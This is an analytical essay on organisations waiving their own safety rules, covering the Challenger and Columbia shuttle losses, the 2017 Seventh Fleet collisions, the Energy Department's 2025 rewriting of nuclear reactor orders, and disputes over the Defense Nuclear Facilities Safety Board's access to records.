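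**Delay can do harm.** Alexander Hamilton, defending the president's power to pardon rebels without waiting for the legislature, wrote that "the loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." In an emergency, complying with a requirement can do so much damage that an impartial authority would clearly waive it, and waiting for permission adds to the damage. The operator should then be able to act at once, but the emergency justifies its waiver only until an outside authority has had time to decide. An organisation can't claim the same urgency because of a deadline that it or its superiors chose, such as the 4 July target for the government's pilot reactors.

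**Other protections may be enough.** Vermeule argued that designers should add precautions until the next one's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and that taking the decision away from an interested party is only one possible precaution. For example, Congress can expel its own members only by a two-thirds vote, and any raise it gives itself takes effect only after an election. A waiver procedure can likewise leave the decision with the operator but require a second signature or an expiry date.

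Such protections depend heavily on who can see the decision. At the Constitutional Convention, Roger Sherman worried that legislators would set their pay too low, since the public would be watching. An official who signs an unpublished waiver faces no such pressure. Secrecy hurts even an organisation that decides correctly, because outsiders can't tell its good waivers from its bad ones. The legal blog Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* argued similarly that a president who shuts down an investigation into himself may be innocent, but will persuade almost nobody who doubted it.

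## Accumulated waivers on the space shuttle and in the US Seventh Fleet

NASA repeatedly waived safety requirements for its own operations before it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The US Navy did the same before two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017. Thirty-one people died in these accidents. Investigators criticised how each body handled its exceptions, but showing that the waivers caused the accidents is harder.

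### Challenger: the O-ring launch constraint

The shuttle's two boosters were stacks of steel segments filled with solid fuel. "Field joints" connected the segments to each other, and a separate joint connected the casing to the nozzle. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, with the secondary ring backing up the primary.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters. A 1980 Marshall letter made any open problem with a critical part a "launch constraint" until engineers had resolved it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced how Marshall applied this rule to the O-rings.

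In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown two months earlier and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, although NASA's model predicted at most 0.090, and had begun to erode the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint together with the centre's problem assessment committee. He also had the power to waive it, and told the commission, "I have ultimate responsibility for the launch readiness of the Solid Rocket Boosters."

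Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, between July 1985 and January 1986. On five of them, the O-rings again showed heat effects or damage. Mulloy thought a launch constraint meant that managers had to present the data at the review before each flight and check that the latest damage was within their experience. Brian Russell, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, thought it meant that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. Mulloy's version was much weaker, because each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, that damage became part of the experience managers used to judge the next case.

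Mulloy did have a technical reason for flying. Before launch, technicians tested each joint by pumping gas between its two O-rings. At 100 pounds per square inch (psi), heat-resistant putty inside the joint could hide a primary O-ring that wasn't sealing, and Mulloy believed that this had happened on the damaged flight. NASA therefore tested later nozzle joints at 200 psi, in effect a compensatory measure. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could shoot through them onto the O-ring. Nozzle O-rings had shown problems on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 psi, 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol said they had known that the test could do this.

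Few people outside Marshall's booster project knew about the waivers, so few could have objected to them. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme manager. In its chapter on the launch decision, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither he nor the headquarters official above him knew of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. The briefing papers for the flight reviews mentioned neither the constraint nor the waivers, although a headquarters review in July 1985 had included an analysis of why the nozzle joint's primary ring failed.

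The constraint then disappeared from the records. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for six months or more. Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although he and his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When the commission's chairman asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry dated 23 January 1986 recorded the problem as closed.

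Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake, that he had rejected Thiokol's request, and that the constraint had still been in force and waived for Challenger. He said it hadn't come up at Challenger's flight review because the tracking system showed the problem as closed. That explanation fits the dates poorly, since the main review took place on 15 January, eight days before the entry, though a December entry had noted the request. The commission found no record of a waiver for Challenger's last flight.

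Challenger took off on 28 January with its booster joints at about 31°F (−1°C). Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, but the company's managers reversed that advice after NASA officials disputed it. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

The leak was in a field joint, but the constraint had come from damage to a nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't put a constraint on the field joints too. He said he hadn't really thought about it, then suggested that erosion of a secondary ring had seemed new and more serious. If NASA had obeyed the constraint, it would have stopped flying until it dealt with the nozzle joint, but it might then have resumed with the same field joints.

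An earlier, less famous waiver did cover the field joints. Under NASA's 1977 requirements, most shuttle systems had to be "fail-safe", meaning able to suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully. By late 1982, Marshall's managers had concluded from tests that the secondary O-ring might not seal once pressure in the booster had bent the joint, so they stopped classifying the joint as having a backup. The joint therefore no longer met the requirement. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied this and said that people had regarded the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program."

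Not everyone who approved this waiver took it literally. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme's manager, believed that the second ring would work except when a joint's parts fitted together unusually badly, but the waiver didn't include that qualification. Almost two years later, a headquarters review accepted further O-ring damage partly because of "redundancy", even though a lack of redundancy had made the waiver necessary.

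The commission concluded that waiving launch constraints "appears to have been at the expense of flight safety", and that no system required every level of management to consider such waivers. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. One commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each safe flight as a reason to lower its standards a little. Vaughan later called this pattern the normalization of deviance.

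### Columbia: 3,233 waivers

By 2003 NASA had thousands of standing waivers. It kept a Critical Items List of ways shuttle parts could fail, and the worst category, Criticality 1/1R, covered failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's policy was not to fly with such an item, but it could waive that rule if it couldn't redesign or replace the part. Managers in the shuttle programme granted the waivers, and the programme also had to keep flights on schedule.

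The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted what had built up:

| Category | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Hazards on the Critical Items List | 5,396 |
| Of those, Criticality 1/1R | 4,222 |
| Of those, covered by waivers | 3,233 |
| Waivers that nobody had reviewed in ten years | More than 36% |

NASA had waived its policy for about 77% of the most dangerous items, and at least 1,160 of those waivers had gone a decade without review. The board took this as a sign that NASA was "not aggressively monitoring changes in system risk." NASA's database included waivers, but only the most expert users could search that part effectively.

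In 1988, an outside committee that examined NASA's risk management after Challenger found that waiver decisions were subjective and lacked consistent criteria. The written justifications seemed biased towards proving a design safe, and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. In 1999, after several close calls, another outside team found deficiencies in how the shuttle programme tracked waivers.

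Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole in its heat-resistant leading edge. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up. All seven astronauts died.

The foam strike does not appear to have involved a formal waiver. According to the board, managers had come to accept foam strikes of any size as "not being a safety-of-flight risk", which is closer to reclassification. Foam had struck a booster two flights earlier. At the review for the next mission, managers repeated old arguments for accepting foam loss, and at Columbia's review nobody discussed the strike. The board noted that this omission may not have violated NASA's procedures. NASA's problem database also included a foam strike only if managers had formally declared it an anomaly, so it undercounted the strikes.

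The fail-safe requirement would not have revealed the danger either. The 1977 text exempted the thermal protection system, the heat shielding that the foam damaged, so NASA needed no waiver to fly without a backup for it, and a count of waivers would have missed the decisions that mattered most here. The shielding was on the Critical Items List, and a hazard report covered debris strikes, but the board judged the report useless for making decisions.

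The board put much of the blame on how NASA was organised. Managers relied on past success when they should have tested the shuttle, and the programme funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it. In the board's view, NASA had let the critical items and waivers multiply without trying hard to reduce the problems behind them. Warwick, writing for Flightglobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended giving power over waivers to an independent engineering authority.

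Before the shuttle flew again, NASA spent two years reviewing all its waivers, including those for less critical parts. It reduced the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005). Many of the deleted waivers were for parts that NASA had redesigned or no longer flew, and some were duplicates. A single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers, so the board's count of 3,233 is a poor measure of how many separate dangers the crew faced. But the number of waivers was itself a hazard, because managers had to find the ones that still mattered among thousands that might not.

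### The Seventh Fleet: expired certificates

The US Navy requires the crews of its warships to earn certificates in areas such as seamanship and air defence, and to train and qualify again when these expire. Ships based in the United States had time set aside for this between deployments. In May 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that ships based in Japan, which serve in the Seventh Fleet, did not. Their crews had to fit training around almost constant operations.

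A ship with an expired certificate could go to sea under a risk-mitigation plan, which described how the ship would manage the risk until its crew requalified. These plans were waivers with compensatory measures. The Navy needed the ships at sea, and its own commanders approved the plans.

In its September 2017 testimony to Congress, *Navy Readiness*, GAO reported that 37% of the warfare certificates held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June. More than two-thirds of those had been out of date for at least five months. The expired share was over five times what GAO had reported two years earlier. Eight of the eleven crews lacked a current certificate in seamanship, according to other figures given to Congress that month. These figures don't show how many mitigation plans the Navy had approved or what the plans required.

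On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors drowned. On 21 August, the USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten more died. Both destroyers were based in Japan.

The Navy concluded that its crews could have avoided both collisions. On the Fitzgerald, the officers on watch saw the danger too late, did not manoeuvre in time and failed to call the captain. On the McCain, sailors became confused while transferring control of the steering and engines between consoles. Some of them were temporarily assigned from another ship with different controls. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, blamed the McCain collision on poor oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures.

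A wider Navy review, published in late 2017, covered the mitigation plans and found that commanders had kept accepting missions their ships weren't ready for, and that risk had built up gradually until people no longer recognised it. The Navy cancelled the existing plans for ships based in Japan, inspected the ships to see whether they were fit to go to sea, and set up a new command there to oversee training and certification. Cancelling the plans made the requirement binding again, but crews could meet it only if the Navy gave them time to train, which meant accepting fewer missions.

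### Do the accidents prove that waivers are dangerous?

These three cases are well documented because people died. Nobody has counted the waivers that did no harm, so accident reports cannot establish how often a waiver leads to disaster.

A member of the Columbia board told TIME that many shuttle waivers were legitimate and that "every launch is going to have them." The shuttle completed 87 missions between the return to flight after Challenger and the loss of Columbia, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). If all of those missions had waivers too, waivers alone can't explain why Columbia's last flight ended in disaster and the others didn't. Judged by a simple count, O-ring waivers would even seem to make flights safer, since all six flights with a recorded waiver landed safely and Challenger's last flight had none on record.

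The Navy's figures are also weak evidence that expired certificates caused the collisions. Suppose the Fitzgerald and the McCain were both among the eight of eleven ships without a current seamanship certificate. The chance that two ships picked at random would both come from those eight is (8/11) × (7/10), or about 51%, so the overlap would be unsurprising even if expired certificates made no difference. The certificates also lapsed for reasons that could cause accidents in other ways. Crews were overworked as well as undertrained, and a tired officer can misjudge another ship's course even with a valid certificate.

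NASA's managers made a similar mistake with temperature on the night before the Challenger launch. They looked only at earlier flights with O-ring damage, which had joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Studying waivers only through accidents also leaves out the cases without accidents that are needed for comparison.

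A better test would compare similar operations with and without waivers, and would count minor damage as well as disasters. The figures on leak-test pressure come close to this, because they include flights on which the O-rings were fine. They suggest that NASA's compensatory measure did harm, and would suggest this even if Challenger had landed safely. They are stronger evidence than the accident itself, but they aren't conclusive, since there were only 24 flights and NASA had switched to a new brand of putty a few months before it first raised the nozzle test pressure.

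Some of the investigators' findings were defects in record-keeping that would have been defects even after a safe flight. NASA's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed while the responsible manager considered it open. The officials who approved the launch didn't know about six waivers of a constraint on a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Luckier organisations may have equally bad records that go unnoticed, because few of them are investigated as thoroughly.

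The Navy case is good evidence for expiry dates, even though the collisions still happened. Because the certificates had end dates, GAO, an outside auditor, could count how many had lapsed, and it was reporting the problem two years before the collisions. It could not have got the same warning from a permanent waiver. But an expiry date does little if the same people can easily renew the permission. Mulloy had to decide whether to waive the O-ring constraint for each flight, and he waived it every time. In the Seventh Fleet, a mitigation plan let a ship keep sailing after its certificate expired.

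When NASA finally reviewed its waivers, it found that it could delete around 90% of them, many without changing anything on the shuttle. The case for regular review rests mainly on this finding. It suggests that most of the waivers did not involve an urgent danger, which weakens any claim that thousands of them made disaster inevitable. It also means that for years NASA's list was too cluttered for managers to see which risks they were still taking.

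## Rewriting the rules in place of waiving them

An organisation that can change a requirement may never need to waive it. In 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) rewrote a rule on discharging radioactive liquid into town sewers, replacing "prohibited" with "should be avoided". The change applied to reactors that DOE was trying to start by 4 July 2026. Under the old wording, a reactor company would have needed a waiver to discharge the liquid.

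Rewriting a rule can be better than waiving it when many operations need the same exception, because the change treats them all alike and avoids an accumulation of waivers like NASA's. But a rewritten rule has no end date unless its author adds one, and no operation has to show that it can do without the old protection. Auditors also can't count the exceptions the way the Government Accountability Office counted the Navy's expired certificates, because an operation that relies on the new wording is in compliance.

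### The reactor programme

Executive Order 14301, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the energy secretary to revise the Department of Energy's (DOE) regulations and procedures to "significantly expedite" reactor approvals. The order also required a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal that at least three would reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Both instructions appear in DOE's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the technical standard that sets out how companies get approval.

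DOE based its legal authority on the Atomic Energy Act's exception from NRC licensing, 42 U.S.C. 2140, for reactors "under contract with and for the account of" the department. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* explained that the companies have to use their own money and sites, which makes the exception an awkward fit. DOE classifies the reactors as test reactors for research rather than commercial demonstrations, a distinction that POWER Magazine described as exploiting a regulatory grey area. The programme depends on this reclassification, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it is lawful.

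DOE can change its regulations only after public notice and comment, but it can change its orders internally. Worker safety is covered by a regulation, so DOE had to publish its proposed changes. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* describes them. In the meantime, the variance discussed earlier gave the companies relief and left a file that outsiders could eventually read. The requirements on security, radioactive waste and accident investigations were largely in orders, which DOE rewrote without any company having to apply for relief.

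Officials had told industry executives in June 2025 that safety staff, mostly at Idaho National Laboratory, would rewrite the orders. In *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, NPR journalist Geoff Brumfiel (2026) dated the work to autumn and winter. The covers of several orders give an approval date in August, the month DOE named the first companies.

DOE left the old orders in force. Each new order applies "in lieu of" an existing one only at facilities under the Office of Nuclear Energy, which runs the pilot programme. If another part of DOE had built a similar reactor on its own authority, it would still have had to follow the old orders. In effect, DOE gave one office's projects an exemption that they did not have to apply for and that has no end date.

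### Old and new provisions

Brumfiel reported that the new orders were about 750 pages shorter than the old ones, leaving about a third of the original length. Security accounts for roughly 480 of the missing pages. Page counts are a poor measure of safety because a long rule may repeat itself or duplicate a regulation that still applies, so the wording is better evidence.

| Subject | Earlier orders | New orders |
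| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Seven directives totalling over 500 pages, with detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours | One 23-page order that sets general goals and leaves much of the detail to each site |
| Sewers | Radioactive discharges into sewers not owned by the federal government "prohibited", with limited exceptions | Discharges "should be avoided" unless they meet certain conditions |
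| Groundwater and water supplies | Operators had to use the "best available technology" to protect water supplies from radioactive discharges | No such duty; operators must consider avoiding or minimising groundwater contamination, and monitoring "may be implemented, as appropriate" |
| Radiation exposure | Operators had to keep doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably could | The limit for the public stays at 100 millirem a year, without the duty to go lower |
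| Accident investigations | A lower dose to a worker triggered an investigation | A higher dose triggers one |

The Department of Energy's *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment* (2025) contains the new sewer rule. Its conditions are sensible. For instance, the material should dissolve readily in water, and the treatment plant should be told about unusual discharges. But DOE's authorization standard defines "should" as a recommendation, so a company that ignored these conditions probably would not violate the order. Operators still may not use soil to filter radioactive liquids, and their releases into the air must still meet federal pollution standards.

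The same order exempts federally owned sewers from the requirements of a paragraph it doesn't contain. The mistake is trivial and probably left over from an earlier version, but outside readers tend to catch such mistakes when they can comment.

Under the Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations* (2025), the assistant secretary for nuclear energy, whose office runs the pilot programme, weighs a list of criteria and decides whether to appoint an investigation board. The board's members must be independent of the managers responsible for the facility. Raising the dose that triggers an investigation may save effort on minor events, but it will also make the programme's record look cleaner, whether or not the reactors are safer.

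The rewriting also made future waivers easier to get. An official in the Office of Nuclear Energy decides requests for exemptions from the new orders within 14 calendar days, less time than the Department of Energy's (DOE's) usual process allows for advice alone. Under DOE's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025), a site's security plan counts as approved if the responsible federal official doesn't object in writing within five business days. The same procedure applies to a waiver of the plan, so a waiver can take effect without an official deciding to grant it.

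The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Onsite Nuclear Facilities* gives the final decision on starting a new reactor to the secretary of energy, who was also responsible for meeting the July deadline. It also creates a "Concierge Team", whose members report directly to the secretary, to help each applicant through the process. Brumfiel pointed out that this could let senior officials press the safety reviewers to hurry.

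### Disclosure and publication

The companies had the new orders before the public did. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of them and broke the story on 28 January 2026. By then, about 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were using the orders to review 11 reactor designs.

DOE told NPR that it had shared early copies with the companies as part of an "iterative effort" and expected to publish the directives later in the year. The copies NPR had seen were not marked as drafts, and their covers read "Approved". DOE did keep revising after approval. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) has an approval date of August and a change dated October. But continued revision doesn't explain why the companies could read a rule in use when their neighbours couldn't.

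The secrecy was partial. The Department of Energy (DOE) marked its authorization standard for unlimited public distribution, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, has a copy on its website that appears to date from December 2025. A specialist could therefore have known that DOE was building a new framework, but not what had been removed from the orders.

In late February, DOE answered a freedom-of-information request from NPR by announcing that the orders were public. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that they were on the website of DOE's Idaho office. Anyone could now check NPR's account against the old and new texts, but the cuts remained in the published orders. DOE amended one order that month, *Facility Safety* (2025). Its opening paragraph had covered reactors and other facilities authorised by the Office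 of Nuclear Energy, and the amended version covers the office more generally.

Publication also came too late for comments to make much difference to the first reactors. Antares Nuclear and Radiant Industries had already announced that they had completed their preliminary safety analyses with DOE.

### The arguments over the cuts

DOE defended the changes by saying that removing unnecessary requirements would encourage innovation without jeopardising safety. The new policy gives this claim some support. It keeps DOE's existing guideline of 25 rem for protecting the public in an accident (250 times the annual public limit) and adds a design goal of 5 rem at the site's public boundary in the worst accident that designers must plan for. DOE presented this goal as a fivefold increase in the safety margin, but the policy classes it as an "aiming point", not a requirement, so a company can miss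 it and still comply.

DOE also had a reasonable case for reconsidering the rule that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Kathryn Huff, who led the Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that some people had applied ALARA well beyond what was reasonable. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agreed that the rule had cost the industry money but didn't think it had been a serious problem. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, expected its removal to allow thinner concrete shielding and longer shifts, which would cut costs and could raise workers' doses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much money it saves and how much doses rise, and DOE gave general assurances that didn't establish either amount.

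The order of events is harder to defend, because DOE began removing ALARA from the orders in August 2025, months before Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved ending it in a January 2026 memo. DOE then told NPR that "the ALARA standards have not changed", even though it acknowledged the removal.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, objected most strongly to the security order. He told Brumfiel that it let companies "write their own ticket", and he was worried because several designs use more highly enriched uranium, which could attract thieves. He is right on the first point, since the order leaves many specifics to local analysis. His warning about another Three Mile Island is less convincing for the first test reactors, at least in terms of size. Valar Atomics planned to begin tests of its Ward 250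 at 100 kilowatts of heat, a tiny fraction of a commercial plant's output.

In a separate statement, *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, Lyman (2026) called the legal framework for the test reactors "dubious" and feared that the weaker standards would spread to commercial plants.

Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until 2025, argued that removing detail from the orders might not make reviews any simpler, because the detail had told contractors how to comply. Trump fired Hanson from the commission, which may colour his view of the administration but doesn't affect this argument. Campbell worried that companies would follow the softened orders and break other laws without realising it. A discharge that DOE merely discourages may still violate the Clean Water Act, and DOE can't change that by rewriting an order.

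Hanson and Huff both thought the secrecy would damage public trust. This objection holds even if every cut was justified, because the companies' neighbours had no way to know that.

### What had happened by December 2026

DOE beat its target. Antares's Mark-0 reached criticality at Idaho National Laboratory on 4 June (KSAT, *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone*, 2026). Ward 250 followed in Utah on 18 June, becoming the first reactor authorised by DOE to run outside the national laboratories (POWER Magazine, *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*). Deployable Energy's Unity also started in June, and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X became the fourth on 4 July (Department of Energy, 2026).

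Experts who had doubted that the new orders would help DOE get three reactors running in time now look too pessimistic about the date. It isn't clear how much the orders sped up the work, since the companies also had private money, a government laboratory and the secretary's attention.

The successful starts provide little evidence about safety. Ward 250 and Aalo-X reached criticality at "zero power", a test of the physics that produces almost no energy. Valar argued that "power operations prove the engineering", and it began raising Ward 250's power afterwards. Even if all four starts went perfectly, they would rule out only failure rates above about 53% per start, at 95% confidence.

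The new orders will outlast the deadline that prompted them. Nuclear News' *DOE Nuclear Energy Launch Pad “extends and expands” pilot programs* (2026) describes the successor to the pilot that DOE announced in March 2026. In August, DOE announced a much wider revision called Project Velocity, which changed 46 directives for its laboratories and plants and cancelled four. That month it also approved a department-wide security order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which moves the rest of DOE to a more flexible, risk-based approach.

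Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund DOE, asked its acting inspector general on 20 November to investigate Project Velocity. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked whether contractors had drafted any of the new language and what risk analyses DOE had done. A good waiver file would contain both answers. The letter is only a request, and it concerns the August revision, not the reactor orders.

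A reactor that sells commercial power will still need an NRC licence. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants support their case with data from DOE or military demonstration reactors (Patel, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, 2026). Applicants must still show that they meet NRC requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety, according to the commission's announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). This partly answers Lyman's fear that the weaker standards will spread, provided the NRC makes its own judgement. Allison Macfarlane, another former NRC chair, doubted that it was still independent. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reported that Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer, had told colleagues to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

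### A test for disguised waivers

A rewritten rule is effectively a waiver if its main purpose is to excuse an identifiable operation that would otherwise have needed an exception. Outsiders can rarely prove that purpose, but four questions can help them judge it. The NRC's October rule is a useful comparison because it came from the same push for faster reactor approvals.

| Question | DOE's reactor orders | NRC's rule on demonstration data |
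| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the change come when a project needed it? | Yes: DOE approved several orders in the month it named the companies, 11 months before the deadline | Partly: it came after the first test reactors had started but before they could sell commercial power |
| Did the author give reasons for the specific change? | Mostly general ones, such as speed and flexibility | Yes: to avoid repeating technical work that already exists |
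| Did the public get notice beforehand? | No: the companies saw the orders first | Yes: the NRC proposed the rule in April, received 136 comments and clarified it in response |
| Does the benefit go mainly to pending projects? | Yes: DOE left the old orders in place elsewhere | Largely, but applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements |

Timing is the weakest of these signs, because people often discover that a rule is bad only when a project runs into it. A lack of notice is stronger evidence unless there was an emergency, and DOE had only a deadline. One test of who benefits is whether the organisation would have made the change if the project had been cancelled. Project Velocity suggests that DOE might have shortened its rules eventually. But in 2025 it relaxed them only for the office with the deadline, and on the evidence available then, the reactor orders were a disguised waiver.

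The same questions apply when an agency changes which uses of AI count as high-impact, or when an AI developer revises its safety framework shortly before releasing a model.

An organisation that wants to show its revision is honest can publish, alongside the new rules, a list of its current projects that would have broken the old rules, with a reason for allowing each. This would restore the list of exceptions and much of the justification that a waiver provides. DOE's list would have been short, since there were only 11 projects to check.

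## Oversight bodies that can refuse or reverse a waiver

Publishing a waiver lets outsiders object to it, but the operator can ignore them unless somebody can make it respond. External oversight means review by a body that the operator doesn't control. The powers of these bodies range from only reading the records to shutting the operation down.

| Power | What the overseer can do about a waiver | Example |
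| --- | --- | --- |
| See records | Find out that it exists and check the reasoning | US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
| Advise and require an answer | Make the operator defend it in public | The same board, when it has enough members |
| Refuse consent | Keep it from taking effect | UK Military Aviation Authority |
| Order a stop | Halt an operation that relies on it | Washington Metrorail Safety Commission |

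The power to refuse or stop a waiver is of little use without the right to see records, because an overseer can't act on a waiver it doesn't know about.

### Advice that requires an answer

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, amid growing concern about how well the Department of Energy (DOE) protected workers and neighbours at its nuclear weapons sites. Congress made the board an adviser and left regulation with DOE. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), by a senior official in DOE's clean-up office, quotes the law's description of the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these sites.

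The board's main tool is the formal recommendation. If the secretary accepts one, DOE must write and carry out a plan. A secretary who rejects one must report the rejection to Congress. The exchange is public either way. According to DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the board can also hold hearings, subpoena witnesses, obtain documents and impose "reporting requirements", which are formal demands for a report or briefing on a safety problem.

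The board can't give DOE orders, close a plant, or vote on exemptions from the nuclear safety rules. In March 2026, DOE told its field managers that they could disregard any attempt by the board's staff to direct operations on the spot.

The board's advice has still led to safety changes at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. After a 2019 recommendation about hazards there, DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) replaced ceilings in rooms where falling debris might have set off an explosion, and added controls against accidental detonation. The board closed the recommendation about six years later, in January 2025, but listed some problems that remained with one weapon.

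A smaller case shows how an outside body can spot a problem that recurs across sites. The board found cast-iron fittings, which tend to break in earthquakes, in new fire sprinklers at Pantex, having seen a similar problem at Los Alamos in 2016. After the board asked DOE to warn its other sites, the board's staff checked the specifications for new buildings and asked about those that didn't forbid cast iron. NNSA then discovered the fittings in the design of a plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, and the contractors removed them from the design before anyone installed them. These examples come from the board's own budget request, so they are presumably its best ones, but they are specific enough to check.

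DOE can also reject the board's recommendations, and the board can't force it to accept them. DOE rejected a 2019 recommendation on the safety of the Savannah River facilities that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In 2023 the board instead required DOE to report yearly on how it was improving protection for nearby workers in case an earthquake started a fire there. DOE missed the April 2026 deadline for one of these reports.

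### Order 140.1 and the right to see records

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which replaced its rules for dealing with the board. Defense Daily reported that the order sharply limited the board's access to contractors, who do most of the work at these sites. DOE also claimed the power to decide what access the board needed, and to withhold drafts and records of internal deliberation. The board questioned DOE officials about the order at a hearing and said it feared losing access.

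Congress sided with the board in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which allowed the secretary to deny someone access only if the person lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties. The act also barred the board from publishing deliberative material that other laws protect, which makes sense only if the board is entitled to see that material. The Government Accountability Office later found that Order 140.1 had wrongly tried to let DOE decide what access the board should have, and added that even the older law had not restricted access to drafts.

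DOE then replaced the order with Order 140.1A, which accepted the board's right to deliberative material. The two bodies signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022. DOE had written the original order by itself, but reversing it took an act of Congress and nearly four years.

The settlement held for about the same length of time. On 10 March 2026, Sosson and an NNSA official sent DOE's field managers new instructions. Managers were not to give the board draft standards or "executive deliberative information". If they thought a request might fall outside the board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters. Where existing orders conflicted with the memo, the memo "should control".

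DOE's argument has some substance. The board has jurisdiction only over defence nuclear facilities, and its sites include many ordinary buildings. The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions. But the next sentence of that law, which the memo left out, gives the board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its own work. DOE's position on drafts is weaker still, because Congress rejected it in the 2020 act.

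In a letter to the secretary on 29 April, DNFSB (2026) objected that the memo contradicted the law and that officials were already citing it to cut off access. The board's reports support the complaint that access had worsened. DNFSB (2025) reported no denials for the first half of 2025, and DNFSB (2026) reported slow responses but no formal refusals for the second half. In a report to Congress on 10 July, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

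One denial directly concerned self-granted waivers. An NNSA safety official had approved permanent exemptions from the safety analysis rules in Part 830 for a material access area in Zone 4 of the Pantex plant and for the plant's Material Staging Capability project. The board asked for the technical reviews behind the approvals. NNSA refused on 2 June, saying the documents were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

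The exemptions may be sound, but the board can't tell whether the reviewers raised doubts or how the approving official answered them, which is what an overseer most needs to know. DOE's procedure requires written reasons for an exemption, but an official who has decided to approve one will naturally present the case well. An outsider has to see the underlying analysis to judge whether those reasons are good.

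On 11 March, the day after the memo's date, NNSA also paused its cooperation with a safety review by the board's staff. The staff were examining electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be dangerous. They had requested 33 documents and held two meetings. NNSA was considering whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction, and it had still not given an answer by July.

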